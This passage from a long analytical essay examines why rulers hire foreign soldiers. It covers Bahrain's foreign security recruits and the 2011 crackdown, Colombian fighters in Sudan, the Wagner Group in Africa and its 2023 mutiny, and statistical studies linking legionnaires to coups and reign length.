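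Many foreign recruits lived apart from the Shia. The Center reported that most of those in the special forces lived with their families in Safra, an isolated area south of the town where most of the king's relatives live. Davidson describes new villages for naturalised Sunnis, some specifically for men in the security services. In 2010 a policeman from one such village told The New York Times that if the Shia took control, they would "pop out one eye of every Sunni". He evidently believed he had a great deal to lose if the monarchy fell, and Paine expects that fear to make an unpopular guard fight.

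Bahrain has given many of these men citizenship after ten to fifteen years of service, which its neighbours rarely do. Davidson reports a calculation that natural growth would have added 47,000 citizens between 2002 and 2007, and that at least 72,000 others were probably naturalised. Opposition groups estimated in 2010 that the government had added between 65,000 and 100,000 Sunni voters over ten years. These figures include people who never served in the security forces, but naturalising those who did gave the monarchy loyal voters as well as soldiers.

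The Baluch, an ethnic group whose homeland lies across Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan, have served Bahrain the longest. Lutfi's *The Baloch Network behind Bahrain's Regime Stability* traces their service to 1923, when the Al Khalifa imported a unit from Muscat for their first standing army and found that most of the men were Baluch. Within months the government dismissed the majority for failing background or medical checks, then asked those who remained to find replacements. By some estimates the Baluch still make up about 40 per cent of the army's rank and file.

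During his fieldwork Lutfi met the men who do much of this recruiting. Many are low-ranking soldiers who work as drivers, cooks or gardeners in senior officers' homes, so they can speak to the officers directly. They also have relatives and contacts in Baluch communities around the Indian Ocean. When war in Pakistan restricted recruitment there in the 1970s, Bahrain recruited Baluch elsewhere. Recruiting through relatives risks filling units with kinsmen who can act together, as in the old Bengal Army. The Baluch are less isolated than other recruits. Many live in ordinary neighbourhoods of Manama, the capital, and some have married into Sunni Arab families, so most of their local ties are probably to the Sunni minority.

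### The uprising of February and March 2011

On 14 February 2011, after revolts had toppled the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, Bahrainis began protesting for political reform and occupied the Pearl Roundabout in Manama. Police cleared it before dawn on 17 February and killed four people. The next day soldiers fired on marchers who were trying to return. The crown prince then withdrew the army and offered talks, and the protesters reoccupied the roundabout.

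On 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police crossed the causeway from Saudi Arabia into Bahrain. The king declared a state of emergency the next day, and on 16 March Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout again. The Saudis and Emiratis guarded important sites, and the commission of inquiry that the king later set up found no evidence that they had committed abuses. The Saudi and Emirati forces answered to their own governments, while the Pakistanis and other foreigners in Bahraini uniform answered to Bahraini officers.

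The army did relatively little of the killing. Barany concludes that the National Guard and the police carried out most of the crackdown, while the army secured areas they had cleared. According to the US State Department's *2011 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, the inquiry attributed 19 civilian deaths to the security forces. It held the Interior Ministry responsible for 14, the army for three and the National Security Agency for one, and could not identify the agency responsible for the remaining death.

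Barany also writes that the government used mainly Pakistani personnel against the protesters. The death counts do not give the nationality of the men who fired, but Al Jazeera's *Pakistani troops aid Bahrain's crackdown* describes crowds chanting at the police in Urdu because they knew many officers spoke no Arabic. It also reports that advertisements for the Bahrain National Guard appeared in Pakistan in March, and that at least 2,500 former servicemen joined Bahrain's forces over the next two months. Most of these recruits must have arrived after the protesters had lost the roundabout. They helped to police the months of arrests and smaller protests that followed, but they cannot have been the reason the uprising failed in March.

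The men already serving may have stayed loyal because they were foreign, because they were mostly Sunnis facing a largely Shia crowd, or because they knew from mid-March that Saudi troops were backing them. The army's officers were Sunni Bahrainis and also obeyed, so Bahrain may have needed soldiers from outside the Shia majority more than it needed foreigners. Foreign recruits were still useful because the Sunni minority was too small and too divided to supply all the men the king wanted.

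Many Bahrainis blamed the crackdown on Pakistanis in general, and Pakistani labourers who had nothing to do with the police were attacked. This hostility made the foreign policemen more dependent on the monarchy.

### The Emirati foreign battalion

In May 2011 The New York Times reported that the crown prince of Abu Dhabi had hired Erik Prince, founder of the American security company Blackwater, to build a secret battalion of 800 foreigners. According to Davidson's summary of the documents behind the report, Colombians and South Africans entered the UAE posing as construction workers and trained at a desert base. The contract was worth $529 million. The battalion was to carry out special operations, guard pipelines and skyscrapers against terrorists, and "put down internal revolts". One planning document discussed crowds armed only with clubs and stones.

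Prince had orders not to recruit Muslims, because "Muslim soldiers... could not be counted on to kill fellow Muslims". Most UAE citizens are Sunni and the ordinary ranks were full of Omanis and Yemenis, so a shared religion looked like a weakness. Bahrain, by contrast, had sought out Sunni Muslims to police Shia ones. Both rulers wanted men who would not identify with the particular crowd they might have to face.

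There is no public record of the battalion being used against Emiratis. The UAE had no mass protests in 2011, and the government arrested activists who petitioned for an elected parliament. The plan shows what the crown prince feared, but nobody knows whether the Colombians would have fired on protesters.

### Sudanese and Colombians in other people's wars

Gulf rulers have also used foreigners to fight abroad without putting many citizens at risk. Saudi Arabia and the UAE intervened in Yemen's civil war in 2015. That September one missile killed at least 45 Emirati soldiers, a heavy loss for a country with about a million citizens. Colombians, Somalis, Chadians and others fought for the UAE in Yemen, and Barany quotes one expert's claim that Saudi Arabia's ground forces there were almost entirely contract soldiers. Sudan sent the largest contingent. In December 2019 its prime minister said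 the number of Sudanese troops there had fallen from 15,000 to about 5,000.

Many of the Sudanese belonged to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that has been fighting Sudan's army for control of the country since April 2023. Colombians have now fought for the RSF in that war. *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (Shea 2026) presents evidence that an Abu Dhabi company, Global Security Services Group, has hired hundreds of them since 2024. Some were in El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, when the RSF captured it in October 2025 and massacred civilians.

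The evidence for the company's role is strong. The UN Panel of Experts on Sudan established "conclusively" that the company hired the men, according to *UAE Backed Colombian Mercenaries Fighting in Sudan, UN Finds* by Bloomberg, which saw the panel's confidential report in November 2026. The panel also found that the men stopped at a base in Somalia linked to the UAE and operated drones and artillery in the siege of El Fasher. The UN panel on Libya found that an armed group there had helped move Colombians across the border, according to Africanews' *Libya, UAE fuelled Sudan war with Colombian mercenaries, reports find* (2026). The same article reports that the Conflict Insights Group tracked 50 of the fighters' phones and found some at a military training facility in Abu Dhabi. allAfrica's *Sudan* traces another group of Colombians through the Central African Republic in May 2026, so the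 traffic continued after it was first exposed.

It is harder to prove who gave the orders. The UAE denies giving the RSF any military support and says it has investigated the allegations about the company. The United States has sanctioned the retired Colombian colonel who reportedly leads the fighters, but MyJoyOnline's *Libya and UAE fuel Sudan war with Colombian mercenaries, reports find* notes that the US Treasury has not drawn a direct legal link to the Emirati government. However, a contractor quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) said he entered the UAE without a passport stamp and went straight to a military base, where Emiratis trained him. A private company could hardly have arranged that without official help.

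### Why the foreign soldiers have not seized power

Regular pay is the most obvious explanation, since Carthage and Philip II lost control of soldiers they could not pay. Gulf rulers earn most of their revenue from oil and gas and can spend it without an assembly's consent, so their subjects have little influence over the soldiers' wages. Barany found that lower oil income in the years before 2020 had little effect on the hiring of foreigners. But oil money did not protect the kings of Iraq and Libya, whose officers overthrew them in 1958 and 1969.

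Bahrain has less oil than its neighbours, and much of its oil income comes from an offshore field that it shares with Saudi Arabia and that the Saudi state company operates. Bahrain's ability to pay soldiers therefore depends on Saudi goodwill as well as on the price of oil. Lutfi writes that Bahrain has had no oil money for decades and lives by refining cheap Saudi oil, whereas the Carnegie Endowment describes a monarchy that uses oil rents to reward a small coalition of supporters.

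Short contracts cannot explain the loyalty of the Baluch, some of whom have served for decades and become citizens. Such contracts ought to make conspiracy harder, because they leave soldiers little time to organise, but the newest recruits gave Bahrain the most trouble. Soon after the uprising, according to Lutfi, a large group of newly hired Pakistanis organised a protest for better wages. Senior officers then asked foreign soldiers with more than ten years' service to find trustworthy replacements.

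Bahrain ended that protest by deporting the men. Lutfi says it sent home more than 400, while Barany, apparently describing the same episode, says it dismissed and deported 180 in March 2013 for indiscipline. Unlike Carthage, Bahrain could afford to send its soldiers home, and it could recruit others quickly. Foreign workers in the Gulf also get little help from their own governments. Davidson finds that embassies usually stay silent about the treatment of civilian workers, for fear of losing the money those workers send home. The deportations are good evidence that Bahrain could control a pay dispute, but deportation would be less useful against a whole garrison that had already seized the airport.

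A foreign private would also struggle to organise a coup because he rarely commands anyone. Nearly all officers are citizens, and the highest-ranking are often relatives of the ruler. In Bahrain the army, the National Guard, the police and the intelligence service had separate commands, with members of the Al Khalifa family or their allies at the top. These arrangements do not prevent conflict within the family. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) described a hardline faction, led by the army's commander and the royal court minister, that was sidelining more moderate relatives.

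Gulf rulers have lost their thrones to relatives. In Qatar, Hamad bin Khalifa deposed his father in 1995 while the father was abroad. In Oman, Qaboos bin Said overthrew his father in 1970 with the help of British officers in the sultan's own service. Like the Turkish commanders at Samarra, these foreign officers replaced the ruler with another member of his dynasty.

The prospect of foreign intervention gives would-be mutineers another reason to expect defeat. In 2011 Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain within a month of the first protests to keep the Al Khalifa in power, and it would presumably have done the same if soldiers had seized the palace. Saudi Arabia did not then take over Bahrain, a danger Machiavelli might have feared, but Bahrain already depended on it for money and security.

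The United States also has a stake in Bahrain. It has kept a naval headquarters there since the 1940s and had more than 8,000 personnel there in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). During the uprising, it supported the government less firmly than Saudi Arabia did. In 2011 it withheld weapons that the government could use against protesters, and it did not lift the hold until June 2015.

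In the loyalty condition, steady wages keep w high, while control of senior posts and foreign protection keep p low. Rulers can also deport discontented men before they act. Deportation best explains why wage disputes have stayed small, but control of senior posts and the prospect of Saudi intervention probably do more to prevent coups. Six monarchies are too few to separate these causes, though scholars have estimated the effect of legionnaires on coups across many countries.

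### Why rulers began to conscript citizens

Qatar introduced compulsory military service for male citizens in 2013 and the UAE followed in 2014. Kuwait, which had ended conscription in 2001, restored it in 2017. The governments wanted to build reserves, teach young men discipline, improve their health, prepare them for jobs and make them more patriotic. Kristin Smith Diwan, an analyst whom Barany quotes, places national service "squarely at the intersection of regional ambition and national integration". The rulers did not intend to replace their foreign soldiers, and Barany finds that the foreigners' role changed little.

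Some Gulf monarchies came to need soldiers more urgently. Emirati citizens were dying in Yemen. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE and other states closed their borders to Qatar, which then began buying advanced weapons without enough trained people to operate them. In 2018 Qatar extended its national service to a full year. A government can hire a guard from Sudan fairly easily, but it may be reluctant to let foreigners run its air defences in a war with their neighbours or their employers' rivals.

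Arming citizens is also safer where they are a privileged minority. Davidson argues that the presence of so many foreigners raises the status of citizens, who receive housing, public jobs and preferential treatment. Conscripts with these benefits have something to lose if the monarchy falls. Bahrain's government did not follow its neighbours in introducing conscription, which would have armed many Shia.

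Conscription has not yet given citizens more political power. Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. Later that year, after a referendum, Qatar ended elections to its advisory council, which it had held only once. Recruits who serve briefly beside a large force of foreigners cannot easily threaten to leave the ruler without an army, as Prussian citizens might have done in 1813.

### Citizenship and loyalty in the Iran war of 2026

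The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf states. Bahrain's military said it had shot down 194 missiles and 523 drones by the ceasefire of 8 April, according to The National's *Bahrain revokes citizenship of 69 people over support for Iranian attacks* (2026). The American base did not protect the island from attack, and Iran also targeted the base. The Congressional Research Service's *Bahrain* gives a preliminary estimate of at least $400 million in damage there. Iran was striking Bahrain again in November, according to Al-Monitor's *Bahrain cracks down on Shiite clerics as Iran attacks* (2026).

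The Iran war has deepened the Bahraini government's distrust of its Shia majority. Some Bahrainis supported the Iranian attacks, and officials have arrested Shia clerics whom they accuse of encouraging loyalty to Iran. Officials describe the danger as existential (Azhari 2026, *Iran war spurs crackdown on clerics in tiny Gulf state Bahrain*). The government is therefore unlikely to open the army to the Shia. The war may have changed the number of foreign soldiers, but Barany's estimates predate it by more than six years.

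On 27 April Bahrain's government took citizenship away from 69 people. It said the list was made up of people who had sympathised with Iran's attacks or spied for foreigners, and their dependants. Human Rights Watch's *Authorities Strip Citizenship from Dozens of Bahrainis* (2026) found that all 69 were Shia of Iranian descent, that 33 were children, and that one family had held Bahraini nationality for over a century. In 2025 Kuwait revoked the citizenship of almost 50,000 people in a broader review.

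Bahrain's nationality law lets the government withdraw citizenship from anyone who fails in the "duty of loyalty", so a naturalised policeman may not be secure in his status. But he may be harder to deport than a Pakistani on a two-year contract. Bahrain tried to send some of the 69 to Iran and failed. Turkey sent others back, and Bahrain held them in a hotel before moving some to Oman.

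## The Wagner Group in Africa and its mutiny in Russia

The Gulf monarchies enlist foreigners individually and put their own citizens in command of them. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, came to the Central African Republic in 2018 as a complete force with its own commanders and a patron in Moscow. It protected the country's president from rebels and took much of its pay in gold. In June 2023 it mutinied against its patron and marched toward Moscow. Because most of the mutineers were Russian citizens, the mutiny is evidence about hired armies in general, and only the African deployments show what Wagner could do for a ruler as a foreign force.

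### A guard for President Touadéra

Armed groups held more than four-fifths of the Central African Republic when its president, Faustin-Archange Touadéra, turned to Russia for help. The Sentry's *Architects of Terror* (2023) traces the arrangement to a meeting in Sochi in October 2017, where his delegation and Russia's foreign minister discussed political support, security and mining. In January 2018 Russia sent weapons, five soldiers and 170 "civilian instructors" who turned out to be Wagner men. They guarded the president, trained his troops and later led them into battle.

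In December 2020 several rebel groups allied with a former president, François Bozizé, to prevent Touadéra's re-election. They attacked Bangui, the capital, on 13 January 2021 but failed to take it. Touadéra said he had called on both Russia and Rwanda, and that if the rebels had entered the city "it was a guaranteed coup". Rwandan troops and UN peacekeepers also defended Bangui, so it is hard to say whether the city would have fallen without Wagner.

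Wagner and the national army then retook the main towns. Leaked company documents cited in *Malicious Markets* (Dukhan and de Koning, 2026) show about 210 Wagner personnel in the country in July 2018 and nearly 1,500 in September 2021. The Sentry puts the number at about 2,600 by the end of that year, while Russia never admitted to more than 550. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the force shrank to around 1,100 by mid-2022, and Touadéra and Wagner filled the gap with militiamen, some of them former rebels. Touadéra depended on men whom somebody else could move, as the king of France had depended on Swiss regiments that the cantons could recall.

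Wagner also helped Touadéra build a force loyal to him. The Sentry found that about 5,000 recruits joined the army in 2021 and 2022 without the legal procedure or UN vetting. Many recruits in the new units came from the president's ethnic community. These units answered directly to him and his Wagner advisers, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' summary of *Architects of Terror*. Soldiers and militiamen told The Sentry that Wagner's motto outside the capital was "leave no trace", which meant killing everyone, including women and children.

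### Payment in gold

Wagner's most valuable reward was the Ndassima gold mine, in the middle of the Central African Republic. Wagner fighters drove out the rebels there in early 2021, then reportedly beat, arrested and killed independent miners. Experts who studied satellite images for Dukhan and de Koning estimate that the mine can produce more than five tonnes of gold a year, worth about $250 million, though actual output may be lower. In 2024 Wagner's front company paid the government about $42,700 in surface taxes. The 3 per cent royalty on five tonnes would have been about $7.5 million.

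Touadéra's government gave up revenue, and its officials cannot inspect Ndassima. In 2024 Wagner's chief representative reportedly threatened to kill a mining official who tried to investigate. The government also let Wagner register cargo planes as Central African, and Wagner used them to move men and weapons across the continent.

In 2023 Wagner helped Touadéra win a referendum on a new constitution that could let him stay in power indefinitely. The constitution also ended parliament's right to approve mining permits. He can therefore reward his protectors with mining permits, without needing taxpayers' money or parliament's approval, much as Gulf rulers can with oil.

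### How Prigozhin built an army of his own

Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had been a convict and a restaurateur before he won contracts to feed Russian schools and soldiers. Russian law does not permit private armies, and for years the government denied any link with Wagner. Barnard College's *Professor Kimberly Marten Publishes New Article* summarises the political scientist's argument that Wagner extended Russian influence cheaply and kept official casualty figures low.

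The war in Ukraine turned the company into an army. From the summer of 2022 Prigozhin toured prisons and offered a pardon to any convict who survived six months at the front. In January 2023 American officials estimated that he had 50,000 men in Ukraine, 40,000 of them convicts. Like slave soldiers, the convicts had few alternatives, and recruiting them let the government send fewer other Russians to fight. Prigozhin told people who objected to the use of convicts that they could send their own children instead.

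Prigozhin had his own base, recruiters and heavy weapons, but he still needed the state's money and ammunition. Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* reports President Vladimir Putin's statement after the mutiny that the state had paid 86 billion roubles, almost $1 billion, in Wagner's wages and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023. Putin wanted to make the mutineers look ungrateful, and his figures leave out what Wagner earned in Africa. But they suggest Prigozhin could not have kept so large a force in Ukraine for long without the government.

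The Defence Ministry controlled the supply of shells. In furious videos that millions of Russians watched, Prigozhin accused the minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding shells. His men's capture of the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in May 2023 let him claim a victory when the regular army had few. Some observers thought he might become a rival to Putin, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

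### The march on Moscow

On 10 June 2023 Shoigu ordered all "volunteer units" to sign contracts with his ministry before 1 July. Prigozhin refused almost at once, but three days later Putin backed the order, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Prigozhin again says Wagner won't sign contracts with Russia's MoD* (2023) reports. The order would have ended Prigozhin's independence, so it sharply reduced his value of continued service (w in the loyalty condition). It threatened his fighters less, because they could have drawn their wages from the ministry.

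On 23 June Prigozhin accused the ministry of firing missiles at a Wagner camp, which it denied. The consultancy Control Risks considers it credible, though unproven, that Wagner staged the attack (*Wagner mutiny exposes the fragility of political stability in Russia*). That night his men crossed into Russia from Ukraine. By morning they held the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, from which the army was directing much of the war.

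A column of probably a few thousand men then drove north towards Moscow. It shot down several helicopters and a command aircraft, killing about a dozen airmen, but met hardly any resistance on the ground. Putin went on television and called the mutiny treason.

On the evening of 24 June, after talks with Belarusian president Alexander Lukashenko, Prigozhin told his men to turn back. A same-day estimate in RANE's *Putin Uses Prigozhin's Betrayal to Strengthen His Grip on Russia* (2023) put the column roughly 300 kilometres from Moscow when it stopped, though Prigozhin said 200. He agreed to move to Belarus and hand over Wagner's assets to the military, and the government agreed to drop the criminal case, according to ECFR's *Warlords don't end wars*.

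### Why the army stood aside and why the march stopped

Much of the regular army was in Ukraine, and the security services at home did little to stop the mutiny. *The calm after the storm* (2023), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, attributes this partly to a lack of clear orders. Many officials also wrongly assumed that Prigozhin was acting under the Kremlin's supervision, because he had done so for years. The Bulwark's *One Year Later, the Prigozhin Mutiny Still Leaves a Mark* quotes Mark Galeotti, an expert on Russia's security forces, who thinks many officers were willing to "sit it out".

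It is hard to know how much the officers' inaction owed to confusion and how much to calculation, because both would have looked the same from outside. It does fit Paine's point that an army can fail a dictator without joining a coup. A professional officer could expect to keep his career whether or not Shoigu stayed.

No regular unit joined Prigozhin, and no senior official publicly backed him. Some people in Rostov cheered his fighters, but the public elsewhere stayed passive. Burilkov points out in *The downfall of Prigozhin* that he had few friends to call on because he had not risen through the institutions that produced most of Russia's elite. A few thousand men might have reached Moscow, but they could hardly have governed Russia.

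Prigozhin said that he wanted to save Wagner and remove the military leadership, not overthrow the government. He had an incentive to say this after he failed, but it fits the order of events, since he had opposed the contracts for two weeks before he marched. In the loyalty condition, p fell during the day as nobody joined him, while the promise of an amnesty made stopping more attractive. Shoigu kept his post for almost another year.

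Putin received Prigozhin and his commanders at the Kremlin on 29 June. On 23 August, exactly two months after the mutiny began, Prigozhin's plane crashed north of Moscow, killing him and the nine others on board, including Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin. Putin later suggested that hand grenades had gone off inside the plane. OSW cites independent experts who thought a bomb was the most likely cause, and considers the crash an execution. The case resembles that of Carmagnola, a captain whom Venice executed because it could neither trust nor release him.

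If Putin ordered the killing, he also made the next mutiny harder to settle. OSW expects future rebels not to negotiate, because they could not believe his guarantees. The Spanish mutineers at Antwerp in 1574 also refused to rely on a commander's word.

### How the state took Wagner apart

The government took away Wagner's Russian base and heavy weapons. In July 2023 the defence ministry said it had collected more than 2,000 pieces of equipment. Several thousand fighters moved to a camp in Belarus, but most soon left. Some joined the regular army, and others went to Africa. The state left Prigozhin's catering and property companies alone, which suggests it cared more about his soldiers and propaganda than about his money.

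After the mutiny, Putin kept Russia's armed men under separate commands. The National Guard, which had presented itself as Moscow's defender during the mutiny, gained the right to own heavy weapons, and regional governors could now form armed units with Putin's approval. The Moscow Times (2023) described this as a "fragmentation" of the security services that would make them compete more. Such rivalry can help protect a ruler against a coup. But during the mutiny, several separate forces had watched a column drive towards the capital, and each had reason to leave the fighting to the others.

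### Mali's borrowed army

The mutiny changed who controlled the forces protecting Wagner's African clients, although the clients took no part in it. Russia's Defence Ministry took over most of Wagner's African operations and created a state force, Africa Corps. The study *Putin's New Frontier* describes the change as largely bureaucracy and branding, so many of the men were probably the same.

Mali's military rulers, who had seized power in coups in 2020 and 2021, brought in Wagner in late 2021 and expelled French troops and UN peacekeepers. In November 2023 Wagner helped them retake Kidal, a northern town that Tuareg separatists had held for about a decade. In July 2024 Tuareg fighters killed dozens of Malian and Russian soldiers near the Algerian border. Estimates of the Russian dead range from 20 to more than 80. Wagner formally left Mali in June 2025, and Africa Corps took its place.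 The analyst Ulf Laessing says the Russians "forced them to accept the change" (Koena and Banchereau, 2025, *Russia asks Central African Republic to replace Wagner with Moscow's Africa Corps*).

On 25 April 2026 the separatists and an al-Qaeda affiliate, JNIM, attacked towns and bases across Mali. A suicide bomber killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, who had brokered the alliance with Russia. Africa Corps, surrounded in Kidal, negotiated its own safe passage out and called the withdrawal a joint decision with Mali. Nina Wilén, a researcher quoted in Mint's *Russia Bet Backfires for Mali as Rebels Retake Key Desert Town*, says the Russians left their Malian partners behind. Within ten days the Russians had begun to leave two more northern towns. According to Antena 3's *Mercenarii trimişi de Putin să lupte în Mali au fost alungaţi*, about 100 Russians had served beside 400 Malians in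 one of them, Aguelhok, and a rebel spokesman claimed that Russian officers were in constant contact with his side.

Mali's rulers had hired Russian soldiers who had no ties to the population and would not join a rebellion. But those soldiers answered to the Russian government, which could decide that a Malian town was not worth Russian lives. A national army might also have abandoned Kidal, since the attackers had never mounted so large a joint offensive, but it would have had to stay in Mali.

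Russia and the junta remained allies after the withdrawal. Africa Corps has been escorting fuel convoys through JNIM's blockade of the capital, Bamako, reportedly in return for mining concessions and gold-refining deals, according to allAfrica's *What Russia's Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026). On 28 September JNIM ambushed an Africa Corps convoy near Niono, in central Mali. In early October the Malian army retook Kidal after the separatists withdrew, a retreat they blamed on Russian air power, according to allAfrica's *Mali Army Retakes Kidal With Russian Support* (2026). The junta has survived so far, but it now depends on Russia to hold the north and to keep fuel reaching Bamako.

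### Touadéra and his Russian lenders

Russia also asked the Central African Republic to replace Wagner with Africa Corps and to pay in cash. Officials there told Koena and Banchereau in 2025 that the country could not afford to. They preferred to pay in minerals and thought Wagner was more effective. Touadéra also had a personal reason for caution, because Wagner had guarded him for years.

He has resisted with some success. In November 2026 one of his ministers confirmed that Africa Corps was in the country, but said its men were working beside Wagner's, who usually guided them. Clery and Beloumou Olomo report in *In C.Africa, Russia's Wagner Group muscles in on daily life* that Wagner was also selling cheap beer and vodka in Bangui, where a statue of Prigozhin stands outside the Russian cultural centre.

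The allAfrica analysis *How Russia Lost the Ability to Leave the Central African Republic* (2026) argues that neither government can now easily remove this force, because gold pays for it and the state relies on it for basic security. This helps explain why Moscow has struggled to impose its new structure. But the claim that Russia cannot leave is too strong, since more than half of the Wagner men left within months when they were needed for the war in Ukraine.

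Rwandan troops also protect the presidency, which gives Touadéra some security if the Russians leave or demand too much. Relations between the Russians and Rwandans are uneasy, however. Dukhan and de Koning report that in 2024 Wagner men confronted a Rwandan mining company near Ndassima and tried to seize Rwandan permits at the mines ministry in Bangui.

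## Two statistical studies of outsiders in rulers' armies

Individual cases cannot show whether outsider forces usually make a ruler safer, because a mutiny attracts more attention than decades of quiet service. Two studies have examined large numbers of rulers, and their results seem to conflict. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, link slave armies in the medieval Muslim world to shorter reigns there than in Western Europe. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *The dictator's legionnaires*, find that modern autocrats who enlist foreigners face fewer coup attempts and mass uprisings.

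### Reigns in Western Europe and the Islamic world, 700–1500

Blaydes and Chaney compared how long rulers in Western Europe and the Islamic world kept their thrones between the eighth century and 1500. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but after that Christian kings increasingly outlasted Muslim sultans.

Blaydes and Chaney explain the gap by how rulers raised their armies. A European king relied on lords who held land in return for military service, so he had to grant them privileges and later consult them in parliaments. Blaydes and Chaney argue that these limits on royal power made kings safer, since lords with valuable privileges had more to lose by rebelling. A sultan who bought soldiers abroad did not have to bargain with local landowners, so he had more power than a European king, but fewer people had a stake in keeping him on the throne. Blaydes and Chaney suggest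 that this may be why the Glorious Revolution, in which Parliament replaced the king in 1688 and limited the power of his successors, happened in England and not in Egypt.

The gap opened at least partly because European reigns grew longer, so it does not show that slave soldiers shortened reigns. Much of the argument is therefore that slave armies kept Muslim states from developing as Europe did, which is harder to test. The averages compare whole regions, which also differed in religion, law and family life, rather than rulers with and without slave soldiers.

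Feudal armies were dangerous to kings too. The historian Marc Bloch wrote that the first reason a vassal would think of for going to war was to fight his own lord. By Manuel Eisner's count, Europeans murdered 1.1 monarchs for every hundred years of rule in the eleventh century, compared with 0.19 in the eighteenth. This is consistent with Blaydes and Chaney's argument, because they attribute the stability that came after the eleventh century mostly to parliaments.

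### Primogeniture as a rival explanation

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) offer another reason for Europe's longer reigns. More and more kingdoms adopted primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits. An ageing king without a clear heir cannot promise his supporters that anyone will reward them after his death, so they have reason to back a rival early. But an heir who is nearly as old as the king may not want to wait. A young son solves both problems because everyone knows he comes next and he can expect many years on the throne after his father dies.

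They tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. In the table, "election" usually means the elite chose a king from the royal family, and "brother first" means the throne passed to the ruler's brothers before his sons. A monarch counts as deposed if domestic enemies forced him out, murdered him or killed him in a civil war.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Brother first |
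|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign (years) | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age at accession | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Average age gap to successor (years) | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Elected European kings reigned for about nine years less on average than those who inherited by primogeniture, although neither group relied on slave armies. Succession rules may therefore account for some of the difference between Europe and the Islamic world. The comparison is rough, because election was more common in Europe's violent early period. Kokkonen and Sundell control for general trends over time and for parliaments, using Blaydes and Chaney's measure, and conclude that primogeniture substantially reduced the risk of deposition. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* describes later work on 27 European monarchies,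 in which primogeniture was also associated with fewer civil wars over the succession.

Blaydes and Chaney had anticipated the objection, pointing out that primogeniture became widespread only in the twelfth century, hundreds of years after European reigns began to lengthen. Kokkonen and Sundell reply that primogeniture could still have lengthened reigns further. On this evidence, primogeniture cannot explain why the gap first opened, but it may have widened the gap later.

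The length of a reign is an imperfect measure of a ruler's security. Kings who inherited by primogeniture were on average nine years younger at accession than those who followed their brothers, so they could reign longer without being any safer. Short reigns do not always mean a weak regime either, since the mamluks held Egypt for a long time despite them.

Slave armies could also affect succession. Cairo's mamluks removed sultans' sons so regularly in the fifteenth century that no rule of father-to-son succession could take hold. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Blood Is Thicker than Water*, find that relatives protected European monarchs from being deposed, and a man who had arrived in Egypt as a slave usually had few relatives there. Slave soldiers may therefore have shortened reigns in Egypt by preventing a stable dynasty from forming, whether or not they also weakened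 local landowners. The Ottoman sultans had slave infantry too, but a single family kept the throne for centuries.

In *Sons and Lovers*, Wang (2018) compares more than 1,000 Chinese and European monarchs between 1000 and 1800. He disputes the view that European rulers were unusually secure, and looks to marriage and inheritance customs for an explanation. Imperial China was not feudal in the European sense, so if he is right, a ruler did not need feudal lords to reign for long.

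### Foreign recruits in autocracies, 1946–2010

Mehrl and Escribà-Folch expect legionnaires to discourage coups because foreigners in separate units can fight the plotters, and foreigners inside ordinary units make it harder for officers to trust one another and act together. They also expect people to be less willing to protest if they think foreign soldiers will shoot. Their argument challenges the political scientist Sheena Greitens's claim that a dictator cannot organise his security forces to guard equally well against coups and protests.

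Their favourite example is Uganda in 1974, when discontented officers rebelled against Idi Amin and briefly captured Kampala. Amin's personal guard, under a commander from Zaire, and a regiment under a Sudanese officer helped to defeat them. But Amin faced many coup attempts, so his foreign recruits seem to have been better at defeating coups than at deterring them.

The recruitment data come from Grasmeder's *Leaning on Legionnaires* (2021), which identifies 231 policies for recruiting foreigners, adopted by 91 states between 1815 and 2020. To count, a policy had to be public, last at least six months and produce at least 100 recruits. The count excludes policies that applied only to foreigners who shared the nation's ethnic identity, such as Israel's recruitment of Jews from abroad. It also excludes mercenary companies such as Wagner and colonial subjects such as Britain's Punjabi soldiers.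 Grasmeder argues that states recruit legionnaires when they face a serious threat to their territory, when enlisting more citizens would be politically risky, or both.

Mehrl and Escribà-Folch matched these policies with coup attempts and the start of mass protest campaigns in autocracies from 1946 to 2010. Each observation is one country in one year. They used a logistic model, which is designed for events that either happen or do not:

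log[q / (1 − q)] = a + bF + controls

Here q is the chance of a coup attempt that year, so q/(1 − q) is the odds of an attempt. The constant is a, and F is 1 if the state has a legionnaire policy and 0 otherwise. A negative b means a lower risk where foreigners serve. The controls include population, income, military spending, the share of the population in the armed forces, current wars, the time since the last coup attempt, and how far the ruler has concentrated power in his own hands.

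With all the controls, b is −0.672, so legionnaires are associated with odds about half as high (e^−0.672 = 0.51). Halving the odds would reduce an average risk of 6.2 per cent a year to about 3.3 per cent. The paper's estimate of the reduction is a little larger, partly because the 6.2 per cent average already includes autocracies with legionnaires.

| | Coup attempts | Mass uprisings |
|---|---|---|
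| Average risk per year | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Estimated reduction with legionnaires | 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points | About 2.7 percentage points |
| Odds relative to states without legionnaires | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 95 per cent range for those odds | 0.28 to 0.93 | 0.22 to 0.94 |

The last two rows, calculated from the coefficients and standard errors in the models with all the controls, show how imprecise the results are. The data are compatible with legionnaires cutting the odds of a coup attempt by anywhere from 7 per cent to almost three-quarters.

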